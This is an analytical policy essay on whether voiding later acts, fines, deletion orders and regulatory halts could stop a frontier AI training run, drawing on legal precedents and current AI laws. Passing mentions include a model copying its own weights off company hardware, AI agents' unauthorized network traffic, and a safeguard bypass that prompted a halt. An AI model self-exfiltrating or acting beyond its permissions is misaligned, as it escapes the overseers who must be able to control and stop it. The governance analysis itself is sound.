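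Sheinbaum's legal counsel, Ernestina Godoy, also argued that publication was irrevocably complete and that removing it was legally and materially impossible, as La Jornada reported in *Recibe San Lázaro notificación para eliminar reforma judicial del DOF* (2024). The claim of impossibility is hard to accept for a notice in a gazette that also appears online. The government's better argument was that the Amparo Act does not allow claims against constitutional amendments, so an official could doubt in good faith whether the judges had any power to suspend this one.

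The reform still needed other institutions to organise an election. Mexico's electoral tribunal ruled that preparations could continue despite the suspensions, according to Mexico News Daily's *Electoral tribunal green-lights judicial elections, despite legal challenges*. In January 2025 the judiciary's own committee for screening candidates obeyed a suspension and stopped work, but the tribunal let the Senate take over, and the Senate drew the committee's candidates by lot. The committee's refusal to continue achieved little because the Senate could do its job instead.

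The Supreme Court did not resolve the conflict. In November 2024, a proposal to strike down part of the reform fell one vote short of the eight it needed. By then, Congress had amended the constitution to bar challenges to constitutional amendments. In February 2025, the court ruled that the electoral tribunal's decisions on the matter were only opinions and could not invalidate amparo suspensions, but it also ordered the judges who had suspended the reform to review their orders within 24 hours. The election took place that June.

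Work at Turów could continue without anyone recognizing it as valid. The Mexican reform depended heavily on recognition, which it received because officials could cite Congress, the president and the electoral tribunal as authority for ignoring the judges. When an act is void, third parties have a reason to refuse to recognize it, but that reason is weak if other powerful institutions insist the act is valid.

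Congress has since made amparo suspensions harder to obtain. Under amendments in force since 17 October 2025, a claimant must provide at least some evidence of an interest that the suspension would protect. The judge must also find that the suspension would not significantly harm the community or deprive it of a benefit it would ordinarily receive, according to the law firm Galicia's summary *Reforma a la Ley de Amparo* (2025). Judges already had to consider the public interest, so the effect will depend on how strictly they read the new wording. A judge who treats every new road or power line as such a benefit could refuse most requests to suspend one. *La reforma de 2025 a la Ley de Amparo* (Campos Montejo and Acosta Toraya, 2026) suggests that several of the changes could make rights harder to protect unless judges interpret them in the claimant's favour.

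## Does voiding later acts stop a company that is training a model?

A training run can finish even if no one accepts that it is lawful. But a frontier developer also signs contracts, borrows money and sells shares, and those acts are worth much less if the law gives them no effect.

### Which of a developer's acts need the law

A statute that voided anything a developer did in breach of a halt would have very different effects on different activities.

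| Activity | Does it depend on legal validity? | What voiding it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Running the training | No | Nothing while the machines have power |
| Using the model internally | No | Nothing; staff can query it as before |
| Selling access to the model | Partly | Customers can refuse to pay, but keep the answers they have received |
| Licensing the weights | Partly | The licensee loses its permission but still has the file |
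| Publishing the weights | No | Nothing; anyone can still download and run them |
| Renting computing | Yes, for new contracts | A provider cannot rely on the contract, so it may refuse to sign |
| Raising money | Yes | Investors get no valid shares, and lenders cannot enforce the loan |
| Buying insurance | Yes | The insurer need not pay a claim |

Voiding a company's later acts does not stop training or internal use, the two things an overseer would most want to stop if it thought the model itself was dangerous. It also does not stop the company from publishing the model's weights, and voiding the licence that comes with them could backfire. Such licences often forbid harmful uses, and users could ignore those terms if the licence were void.

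Voiding later acts puts the most pressure on a developer that needs money. An investor that pays $100 million for void shares owns nothing, so its lawyers will tell it not to pay. Existing loans may be at risk too, because loan agreements commonly let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower breaks the law. But this pressure takes weeks to build, and a developer with a year's cash can finish its training run before it needs more.

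### Mergers that go ahead without clearance

Private law already has standstill rules that void acts done in breach of them. For example, the EU's Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) covers mergers and takeovers between large companies. The companies must notify the European Commission and may not carry out the deal until the Commission clears it. The Commission normally has 25 working days for a first review and, if it has serious doubts, up to 90 more for a full investigation. If it misses the deadline, the deal counts as cleared.

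If companies complete a merger early, its validity depends on whether the Commission later clears it. If the Commission prohibits the merger, it can order the companies to sell the shares or split up again. The rule on state aid is stricter, because later clearance does not make an early payment valid. The merger regulation also keeps trades on a stock exchange valid unless the buyer and seller knew, or ought to have known, about the breach.

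Voiding works fairly well against a takeover, because the buyer wants the votes and dividends that come with valid ownership, and a bank lending against the shares wants to be sure the buyer owns them. However, a buyer can start running the other company before it owns it, as the telecoms group Altice did when it bought PT Portugal. The European Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in 2018, half for breaking the duty to notify and half for breaking the standstill, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023). Altice's contractual power to influence PT Portugal was enough for a breach, but Altice had also intervened in the company's day-to-day running on several occasions, according to an account on the legal news site Mondaq. In November 2023 the European Court of Justice cut the notification fine to €52.9 million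 and left the standstill fine unchanged, according to JD Supra, another legal news site, which brought the total to about €115 million.

The Commission had by then approved the takeover, so the purchase itself was valid. Voiding Altice's interventions in the running of PT Portugal could not have reversed them, because managers had already followed its instructions, so the remaining remedy was a fine.

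### The bankruptcy stay

When a person or company files for bankruptcy in the United States, section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code immediately bars creditors from pursuing debts that predate the filing. No judge has to issue an order. Judge Richard Posner called this automatic stay "a statutory injunction" against collecting debts outside the bankruptcy court.

Russell and Linda Schwartz filed for bankruptcy in February 1983. In October 1984 the US tax authority, apparently unaware of the filing, assessed a penalty of $65,819 against Russell, and by 1988 it was claiming more than $90,000. Judge Wiggins, writing for a federal appeals court in *In re Schwartz* (1992), held that the assessment had been void from the start. If it had been merely voidable, the couple would have lost, because they had let the first bankruptcy end without challenging it. Wiggins reasoned that debtors should not have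 to spend time and money policing creditors, and that creditors would be tempted to break the bankruptcy stay if a breach became valid after going unnoticed for long enough.

Other courts have held that such acts are only voidable, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Violations of the Automatic Stay Void or Voidable* describes a split among the federal appeals courts. The main argument for this view is that the Bankruptcy Code allows a judge to annul the stay retroactively, which would make little sense if acts in breach of it could never become valid. Wiggins answered that an act can be void unless and until a judge makes an exception for it.

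*In re Patel*, a 2025 appeal described in Jones Day's *First Impressions* (2025), shows why judges want the power to annul a stay retroactively. A bankrupt hotel owner took part in a family arbitration without telling the arbitrator about the stay. When he lost, he claimed that the stay made the award void. If the court had lacked this power, he could have waited for the result and invoked the stay only if he lost. The bankruptcy court annulled the stay retroactively, which validated the award, and the appeals court agreed.

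The stay probably works well against most creditors, because they usually need a court judgment or an entry in a public register to collect a contested debt. But a creditor who tows away a debtor's car still has the car, even if the law treats the towing as void. The clause Posner quotes also lets an individual recover damages, including punitive damages where appropriate, from a creditor who wilfully breaks the stay.

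In *Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago did not breach the bankruptcy stay merely by keeping cars it had impounded over unpaid fines before their owners filed for bankruptcy. The Court read the provision at issue to forbid only affirmative acts that disturb the existing state of affairs. If a halt on AI training used similar wording, a developer whose run had already begun could argue that it was doing nothing new and had simply left its machines as they were. A halt statute should therefore make it a breach to let a run continue.

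### Ordering a company to delete its model

A law can come closer to voiding the trained model itself by making it unlawful to keep. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has done this to companies it accused of misusing personal data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos and could recognise the faces in them. According to *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*, an article by the law firm Akin Gump, the company let only users in three US states and the European Union opt out of face recognition.

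The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from its app's users. Within 90 days, the company had to delete them and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. It could keep material it was otherwise legally required to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to describe what it was keeping and why. Akin Gump notes that Everalbum owed no damages or civil penalties unless it broke the order.

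The FTC relied on the company's sworn statement because it did not run the company's computers, and a deleted file is hard to distinguish from a well-hidden one. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector cannot detect a copy by checking whether anything is missing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. The company's own staff are the most likely to know whether a copy exists.

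The order lets the FTC check compliance by demanding further sworn reports and records within ten days, interviewing employees who agree to talk, and sending investigators posing as customers. These methods might well catch a company that sold a forbidden model, but would be much less likely to catch one that only stored it or used it quietly in-house. The sworn statement puts a named person at risk of prosecution, which a fine on the company does not. But a person who signs without knowing that a colleague kept a copy has not committed perjury, even though the copy still exists.

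The FTC (2023) later agreed an order with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over its use of facial recognition in shops. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them, and to direct third parties to do the same, according to Security Magazine. Under the order, the chief executive must also certify compliance each year, according to the FTC's announcement. Outside assessors check the company's information-security programme, but that does not establish that every copy of an algorithm has been deleted. Oversight therefore again depends heavily on what the company reports. The FTC had reason to doubt those reports, since it accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order and of carrying out many security assessments of its suppliers orally, without keeping the paperwork.

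A halt statute could use the same remedy and require a developer to delete any weights it produced after the halt order. The wording of the Everalbum order would cover a model whose training was partly lawful and partly not. But the developer has to delete the weights itself, so this remedy is an order backed by a sanction, and it works only if the developer obeys or the overseer finds the weights.

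### An order on day 40

A hypothetical developer rents a cluster, a large group of linked processors, for a 90-day training run. The rent is $2 million a day, or $180 million in all, and is due every 30 days whether or not the developer uses the machines. On day 40, an overseer orders the run to stop. In the first version of this example, the only consequence of defying the order is that the law treats any later act done to further the run as void.

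On day 41 the training job that the engineers started on day 1 is still running, and nobody has to sign anything to keep it going. The rental contract predates the order, so a rule that voids later acts does not void it.

By day 60 the run is two-thirds complete, and the second instalment of rent, $60 million, is due. The cloud provider may be nervous, because a court might make it return the payment if the payment is void, and it may be unable to sue if the developer fails to pay. But it is earning $2 million a day and has no duty to stop, so it may ask for the remaining rent in advance. A developer with enough cash can agree, but one that had planned to sell new shares that month to pay the rent would have trouble finding buyers and might have to abandon the run. In that case nullity would have stopped the run, but only because the developer was short of money.

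When the training run ends on day 90, the company has the model's weights, and its engineers can start using them that evening. A court can declare that the company has no right to license the model, but the declaration does not change the weights or prevent the engineers from using them.

Now add a fine of $1 million for each day of defiance. The developer would owe $20 million by day 60 and $50 million by day 90, but obeying would cost it more. It would pay $100 million for 50 days of idle machines, and once the halt ended it would have to rent machines for another 50 days to finish the run. Stopping therefore costs it $2 million a day, even before it counts the sales it loses through delay. A developer that cares only about money will stop if

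*p* × *f* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the overseer detects the breach and collects the fine, *f* is the daily fine, and *c* is the daily cost of stopping. If *c* is $2 million and *p* is one half, the fine has to exceed $4 million a day.

A flat daily fine also deters less as the run nears its end. By day 85, the developer owes $45 million whatever it does next, and finishing the model adds only $5 million. Prison sentences for executives would be harder to dismiss as a business expense, but they too work only if someone discovers the violation.

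Finally, suppose the law also requires the cloud provider to cut the developer off or face a heavy fine of its own. On day 41 the provider closes the account and the run stops, even if the developer disagrees with the order. The developer probably still has a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved part-way through training, and can try to continue elsewhere. If it owns a cluster one-fifth the size, it will need about 250 days to do the remaining 50 days' work. By day 90 it will only be where the original run would have been on day 50.

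A second cloud provider could let the company restart the run much faster. Voiding later acts is useful again here, because the new provider would have to sign a new contract, and a provider that knew of the halt would know the contract was void. In this example, cutting off the service stops the run, and voiding later acts makes it harder to restart.

### Would anyone train a model that nobody may sell?

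Voiding later acts might deter a company from training a model, even without affecting the machines, by making the run pointless. Training is expensive, and developers usually hope to recover the cost by selling access to the model. If investors knew that every sale would be void, few of them would put $180 million into a run. This is a good argument about runs that have not started. By day 40, however, the hypothetical developer has used up $80 million of rent and owes the other $100 million regardless, so stopping saves it almost nothing. Even a modest hope of getting some use out of the model is then enough reason to continue.

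The company could use the model internally. The model might write software that the company sells under ordinary, valid contracts, or produce answers that the company uses to train a smaller model. A statute could also void sales of all such products, but buyers would not know which lines of a program came from a forbidden model, and the overseer might not find out either. An order can forbid internal use directly. Perez notes that the US directive of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Voiding adds nothing to such a ban, because an employee's question to a model has no legal effect to remove.

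Some of the worst harms could also come before any sale. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or its developers could misuse it. She adds that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its own weights off the company's hardware before training was complete. Making the finished model unsaleable would not reduce these risks unless the prospect had already persuaded the developer to stop.

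Secrecy weakens the argument further, because a developer could sell the halted model under an older model's name, and most customers could not tell that the sale was void. Even customers who later found out might not care, since they would already have the answers they paid for. Large customers with lawyers and auditors are more likely to ask questions, so the developer would probably earn less than it would by selling the model openly, but it could still earn something.

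A company's strongest reason to carry on training may be the hope that the overseer will change its mind or that a court will overrule it. Anthropic's models were back in use worldwide on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the directive, once the company had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted it. That halt restricted access, not training, but it shows how short a halt can be. Suppose the invented developer expects to earn $1 billion from its finished model if it can sell it, and sees a 30 per cent chance that the halt will soon end. Finishing the run is then worth $300 million to it on average, at no extra rent, and the penalty would have to outweigh that to deter it.

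Whether the developer gains by defying the halt depends on the legal status of a model finished during it. Later clearance would validate the model's sale under the merger rule, and a judge could validate it under the bankruptcy rule. Under the state-aid rule, later clearance would not validate the sale, so the developer would have to return to its day-40 checkpoint and repeat the last 50 days of training, at a cost of another $100 million in rent. This would remove most of the reward for defiance, but it would be wasteful if the halt had been a mistake. The overseer would also have to tell a properly retrained model from the forbidden one, relying mostly on the developer's own computer logs.

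### When the state trains the model

A government that trains a model does not need to sell it and may want it for its army or intelligence services, so the threat of voiding sales would do little to deter it. But a government needs legal authority for things that a private company can do with its own money. It needs a budget to pay for electricity and an appointment to put someone in charge.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a US project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or refuse important steps, particularly training a new model. The project's leaders or its technical staff could call emergency pauses. Her proposal does not include a voiding rule, but a legislature could add one, for example by voiding any payment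 or order that furthers a training run the board has refused.

If an order to stop reached such a project on day 40, its machines would still be running on day 41, just as the company's were. But an official would have to approve the next electricity bill, and might refuse for fear of personal liability. A private company's cashier would risk much less by paying the same bill, unless the halt statute made the payment an offence. An engineer on the project who declined to continue would also have a stronger defence in a disciplinary hearing, because the instruction to continue was void.

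Voiding orders could matter even more if the government had taken its computers from private firms. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. This might give a government project so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although she adds that the feasibility of using the Act this way is contested. If a halt voided the orders made under the Act, a cloud company could legally take its machines back, and it would have a strong commercial reason to do so if other customers were waiting for them.

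A secret project could, however, hide the order from most of its staff, and a president could tell them that the board had exceeded its powers, as Mexico's government said of its judges. If the project receives its money once a year, a 90-day run can also begin and end before the next budget, so cancelling that budget would not stop it. Releasing the money every month would give officials two or three chances to withhold it during the run. But the run could still finish without that money if the state already owned the machines and had paid for the electricity.

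## How do regulators halt companies whose equipment they do not run?

Voiding a developer's acts does not stop its machines, but regulators often halt private companies without operating their equipment. Airlines usually ground aircraft when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells them to, and mining companies usually stop work when inspectors do.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

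On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day.

| Authority | Grounded the aircraft | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
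| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA at first continued to vouch for the aircraft, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). By the time it acted, more than 40 countries had imposed bans, as MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets in the US* reported. The United States was among the last countries to ground the aircraft, but it was the first of these four to let it fly again. The FAA may have been slow to doubt the design because it had certified it, although the other regulators also had reason to wait for the FAA's review before finishing their own.

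Federal law lets the head of the FAA issue an order that takes effect immediately if he finds an emergency affecting air safety. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), sets out the evidence he had. On the day of the order, investigators had learned from the wreckage in Ethiopia how the aircraft was configured just after take-off. This and better satellite data on its flight path suggested similarities to the Lion Air crash. The FAA acted on "the possibility of a shared cause", without claiming to know what had caused either crash.

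The FAA's order barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX and barred everyone from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for example to move an aircraft into storage or test a repair. The ban took effect immediately and had no end date. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the aircraft had to stay grounded in the meantime.

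A small operator that disobeyed the order risked a fine of up to $13,333 per flight. A flight with 170 passengers paying $150 each brings in $25,500, so the fine alone might not have deterred the operator. But the FAA could also revoke an airline's certificate, which would have ended all its flights, including those on aircraft the order didn't cover. Pilots risked their own licences, and an airline could hardly have flown a banned airliner in secret, with passengers on board and air traffic controllers following it.

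The airlines also had little reason to resist. Boeing itself recommended suspending the whole global fleet of 371 aircraft, according to Courthouse News, and passengers knew that two of the planes had recently crashed. The grounding is good evidence that a regulator can stop hundreds of flights a day without operating the aircraft, but weaker evidence of what would happen if the manufacturer and its customers all fought the order.

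The halt lasted about 20 months. Perez traces the problem to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and to its interactions with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. In August 2020 the FAA proposed mandatory corrections and invited public comments. It approved Boeing's amended design on 17 November. The next day it lifted the ban in a notice, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), and issued a directive that required owners to correct each existing US aircraft before it flew again.

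Airlines also had to retrain pilots and service idle aircraft. The FAA had to approve each US airline's revised training, and it kept for itself the job of certifying every new 737 MAX built since the grounding. These conditions were precise, but airlines had already obeyed the grounding order for nearly 17 months when the FAA proposed the corrections. The original order's only condition for ending the ban was that it was no longer necessary to address the emergency. Detailed restart conditions therefore seem to have mattered more for returning the aircraft to service than for grounding them.

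### The workplace inspector and the mine inspector

Most American workplaces come under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose inspectors cannot order a halt. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, a federal court can restrain an imminent danger at the labour secretary's request. If an inspector finds people working in a trench that is about to collapse, OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* tells the inspector to ask the employer to move them. If the employer refuses, the inspector needs the area director's permission even to post a notice of the danger. The area director then contacts the regional administrator about seeking a court order. A judge can issue an order without hearing the employer, but such an order lasts no more than five days.

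Under the U.S. Code, a mine inspector can order people out of a mine without first going to court. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except a few people such as those needed to remove the danger. The order must be in writing and describe the danger in detail, and it stands until an inspector determines that the danger and its causes are gone. The operator has 30 days to seek review by an independent commission, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order while it considers the case. If the operator disobeys, the labour secretary can ask a court for an injunction.

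Operators do challenge these orders. Knife River appealed to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission after an inspector issued one over a scraper, an earth-moving machine, with defective brakes. The main issue was whether the inspector had reasonably believed the danger to be imminent. This test protects an inspector who acts on good evidence and turns out to be wrong. It is hard to tell how often that happens, because MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set*, the mine-safety agency's public record of withdrawal orders since 2000, leaves out orders that were later vacated.

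Congress considered giving OSHA a similar power in 1970 and refused. The U.S. Supreme Court described the debate in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). A House bill would have let the Labor Department shut all or part of a plant for up to five days, and a Senate bill initially allowed 72 hours. Opponents objected to letting officials disrupt a business so severely without a judge's approval. They also feared that the power would draw the government into disputes between employers and unions. Representative Dominick Daniels, who dropped the shutdown power from his own bill, predicted that officials could get a court order in "a matter of minutes, rather than hours". That seems optimistic, because several officials have to be consulted before anyone approaches a judge.

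The facts of *Whirlpool* show the gap this left. Maintenance workers at an Ohio appliance factory cleaned a mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor, and on 28 June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. On 9 July Virgil Deemer, another maintenance worker, telephoned OSHA about the screen. The next night a foreman told him and a colleague, Thomas Cornwell, to work on an old section of it. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. OSHA's parent department had cited the company over the fatal accident, but the commission that hears such cases took nearly five years to uphold the citation, and then gave the company another six months to fix the hazard.

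The Court upheld a rule protecting employees who refuse dangerous work in good faith when they have no reasonable alternative and no time to go through official channels. Deemer and Cornwell could stop the cleaning because the company needed them to do it. AI engineers have less of this power once a training run has begun, because the run mostly continues without them.

### Holding a drug trial before it starts

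The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial before anyone takes the drug. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must file its plans and wait 30 days, and it can begin the trial if the FDA does not object. If the FDA finds that the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk, or that the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk, it can block the trial with a clinical hold. The FDA can therefore stop a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous.

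The agency can also put a running trial on hold. The company then stops giving the drug to new participants and normally takes existing participants off it, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their safety. To restart, the company answers the FDA's written objections, and the agency has 30 days to respond. The trial stays on hold if the FDA does not respond, even though a company can begin a new trial if the agency says nothing.

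In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a British participant developed neurological symptoms. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA kept the American one on hold until 23 October despite the pandemic. AstraZeneca could not defy the hold, because it would need the FDA's approval to sell the vaccine in the United States. Drug companies also depend on hospitals and doctors to run their trials, and these have their own licences or reputations to protect. An AI developer can train a model without involving such outside parties.

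### The deepwater drilling moratorium

Companies may obey a halt that later fails in court. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The Department of the Interior responded in May with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued.

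In June a federal judge blocked the moratorium, which he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" (quoted in Perez). He faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The FAA also grounded a whole fleet because of two crashes, but those aircraft had nearly identical designs, while the rigs had different owners, equipment and crews. By the same reasoning, an overseer would have a stronger case for halting every copy of a model that had caused harm than for halting every developer after an accident at one.

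The department then withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed his ruling because his injunction covered only the original order. If a court halts only a single decision, the official may therefore make it again.

The moratorium did economic damage, though estimates of the job losses differ widely. Perez cites a study that puts the loss at roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs and the fall in deepwater permits at about 71 per cent. In 2010 the government estimated that 8,000 to 12,000 jobs would be lost, most of them temporarily. The spill also hurt the region's economy, which makes the effect of the moratorium hard to isolate. Some rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

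The department lifted the moratorium in October 2010, ahead of schedule, but did not approve the first new permit for the kind of well it had halted until the end of February 2011. In the meantime, companies had to satisfy new safety rules, including a requirement to show that they could contain a blowout. Rig owners could not tell from the moratorium's end date when work would resume, and because idle rigs cost money every day, some preferred to move theirs elsewhere.

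### Credit Suisse and the licence FINMA did not withdraw

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had far more access to Credit Suisse than any outside body has had to a frontier developer. Between 2018 and 2022 it reviewed the bank on site 108 times and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risk. It had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. In 2021 Credit Suisse still lost about $5.5 billion when the investment fund Archegos collapsed, and had to freeze about $10 billion of its clients' money in funds linked to the finance company Greensill.

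FINMA could order Credit Suisse to correct its failings and hold more capital, but it had no power to fine the bank. Its strongest measure, which it never used, was to withdraw the bank's licence, which would have forced it into liquidation. Customers withdrew their money faster and faster, and in March 2023 the government arranged a sale to UBS, a rival bank. The authorities had also prepared a plan to rescue Credit Suisse by turning its bonds into shares, but they feared this would spread the panic to other banks.

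Withdrawing the licence of a bank with customers around the world might have caused the crisis that FINMA existed to prevent, and the bank's managers could work that out too. The FAA, by contrast, could ground one aircraft model and let an airline keep flying its others. An overseer that could only shut down a frontier developer entirely, including services that hospitals and banks rely on, might hesitate for as long as FINMA did. It would do better with a power to stop a single model or training run. Those who propose placing inspectors in AI laboratories, as bank supervisors do in banks, also have to decide what the inspectors can do when the company ignores them.

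### Would a frontier developer comply?

Companies in these cases had the most reason to comply when they needed a licence, when outsiders could see whether they had stopped, and when they could not delay the halt by appealing. Stated requirements for restarting also gave them a goal. Halting a released model meets these conditions much better than halting a training run does.

| Condition | Model available to customers | Training run |
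|---|---|---|
| The company could lose a licence it needs | Possible where the law requires one for the model's use | Rarely, since training seldom requires a licence |
| Outsiders can see whether the activity has stopped | Mostly, because customers notice | Only with access to the computers or their records |
| The halt takes effect before any appeal | Yes, if the law allows it | Yes, but idle machines are expensive |
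| The overseer states what would permit a restart | Easier if it has found a specific fault | Harder if it fears what the finished model could do |

Some AI companies already need a licence to operate. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the public could see whether its cars were still on the road. Training a model is not visible in this way, and Perez notes that the US executive order on frontier AI of June 2026 expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing for developing new models. A government could threaten to withhold something else the developer needs, such as permission to export its services or a military contract.

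An overseer can check that a company has withdrawn a model by trying to use it, although this would miss internal use or a model sold under another name. Checking a training run is harder, because a data centre can draw much the same power whether it is training a forbidden model or a permitted one. Even people with access to the systems may not understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of its agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. An overseer would need people who could interpret the developer's logs, and some assurance that the logs were complete.

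Halting immediately matters more for a training run than for most of the activities above. If the developer in the earlier example could suspend the halt by appealing, its 90-day run might finish before the court ruled. The rule for mines would prevent this by barring temporary relief. But if the review took 30 days and the developer won, it would have paid $60 million for idle machines. This is a strong argument for requiring a decision within days.

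The restart condition is probably the hardest part to apply to training. Anthropic got its models back into use by fixing one known weakness in their safeguards. An overseer that halts a training run because the finished model might help someone build a weapon cannot point to a similar fault for the developer to fix, and the developer may not be able to prove what the model will do once it is fully trained. The overseer could still set conditions it can check, such as better protection for the weights or an outside test of each checkpoint before training continues.

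An overseer could ask the developer to file its security measures and planned tests before the run began, much as the FDA asks for a trial plan, and could hold the run if they were missing or inadequate. This would avoid halting a run halfway through and paying for idle machines. But the FDA can count on companies to file because they cannot sell a drug without showing the agency the trial results. A developer that never has to show anyone how it trained a model could start the run without telling the overseer.

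## Who can order an AI model halted under the law today?

Aviation and drug regulators have clear halting powers, but few AI laws provide similar ones. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. This count slightly overstates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and others are voluntary standards or company policies. If the chatbot laws count as one entry, seven of the sixteen national and regional entries contain a binding requirement. These seven requirements stop a system in use, a service, or a product's sale, and Perez classes none of them as aimed at developing a model.

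### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Only the EU's AI Act has a binding provision on halting general-purpose models themselves, rather than the systems and services built on them. Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission can request that a developer restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission must consider the step necessary and appropriate, which leaves it considerable discretion. A developer that refuses can be fined under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them.

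Article 93(1)(c) probably does not cover training, or a finished model that only the developer's own staff use. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling all concern a model's supply to other people, and a developer cannot recall a model that nobody else has received. Withdrawing a model from the European market would also leave it available elsewhere. The Commission might still influence a training run indirectly, because a developer that hopes to sell the model in Europe has a reason to listen to the Commission's concerns.

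Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to withhold a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, or to withdraw it if they have already released it. These risks include people losing the ability to shut the model down. But each signatory decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but their main duties do not yet apply. Under those duties, the system's provider must build in a "stop" button, and the company using the system must assign someone who can press it. That company must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions, and the company has no independent way to discover what they leave out.

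National authorities can require the withdrawal or recall of a dangerous system, normally within 15 working days at most, but the AI Act gives them no power over its stop button. A firm that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and must disable the system if it is faulty. It may be unable to do so if the original firm still runs the model.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

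| Law | Who can order the halt | What they can halt | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | The technology's operation and services that use it | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of the Act, which may mean the service | An investigation finds the breach |
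| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | The competent state agency | An AI system | A serious incident |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 35 | The state AI authority | A system that predates the law | A risk of serious harm |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Several regulators | A service | The provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Several regulators | A service | The same |

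Korea's Article 60 has the broadest wording. It covers anyone who develops or uses the technology, so an agency could try to use it against a developer's internal system. The agency would have to show imminent harm to someone's life or body, which would be difficult for a model still in training. Anyone who receives a request from the agency must comply unless they have good cause not to, but the article sets no penalty for refusing.

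The Korean government can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency may ask a company to activate a mechanism that the company never had to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across every central agency could work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how the emergency shutdown might work. It also lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. A company that disobeys the order faces an administrative fine.

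Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and the provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The state agency can also require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Older systems have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and in the meantime the authority can stop one that poses a risk of serious harm. For now, Vietnam can therefore act earlier against an old system than against a new one, because it doesn't have to wait for an incident. The articles containing these two rules, as Perez quotes them, name no penalty for refusing.

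China's powers are mainly about controlling information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a breach. The penalties come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The 2026 measures, in force since 15 July, cover AI services that imitate human interaction. Providers must limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat. Regulators can also fine them up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed.

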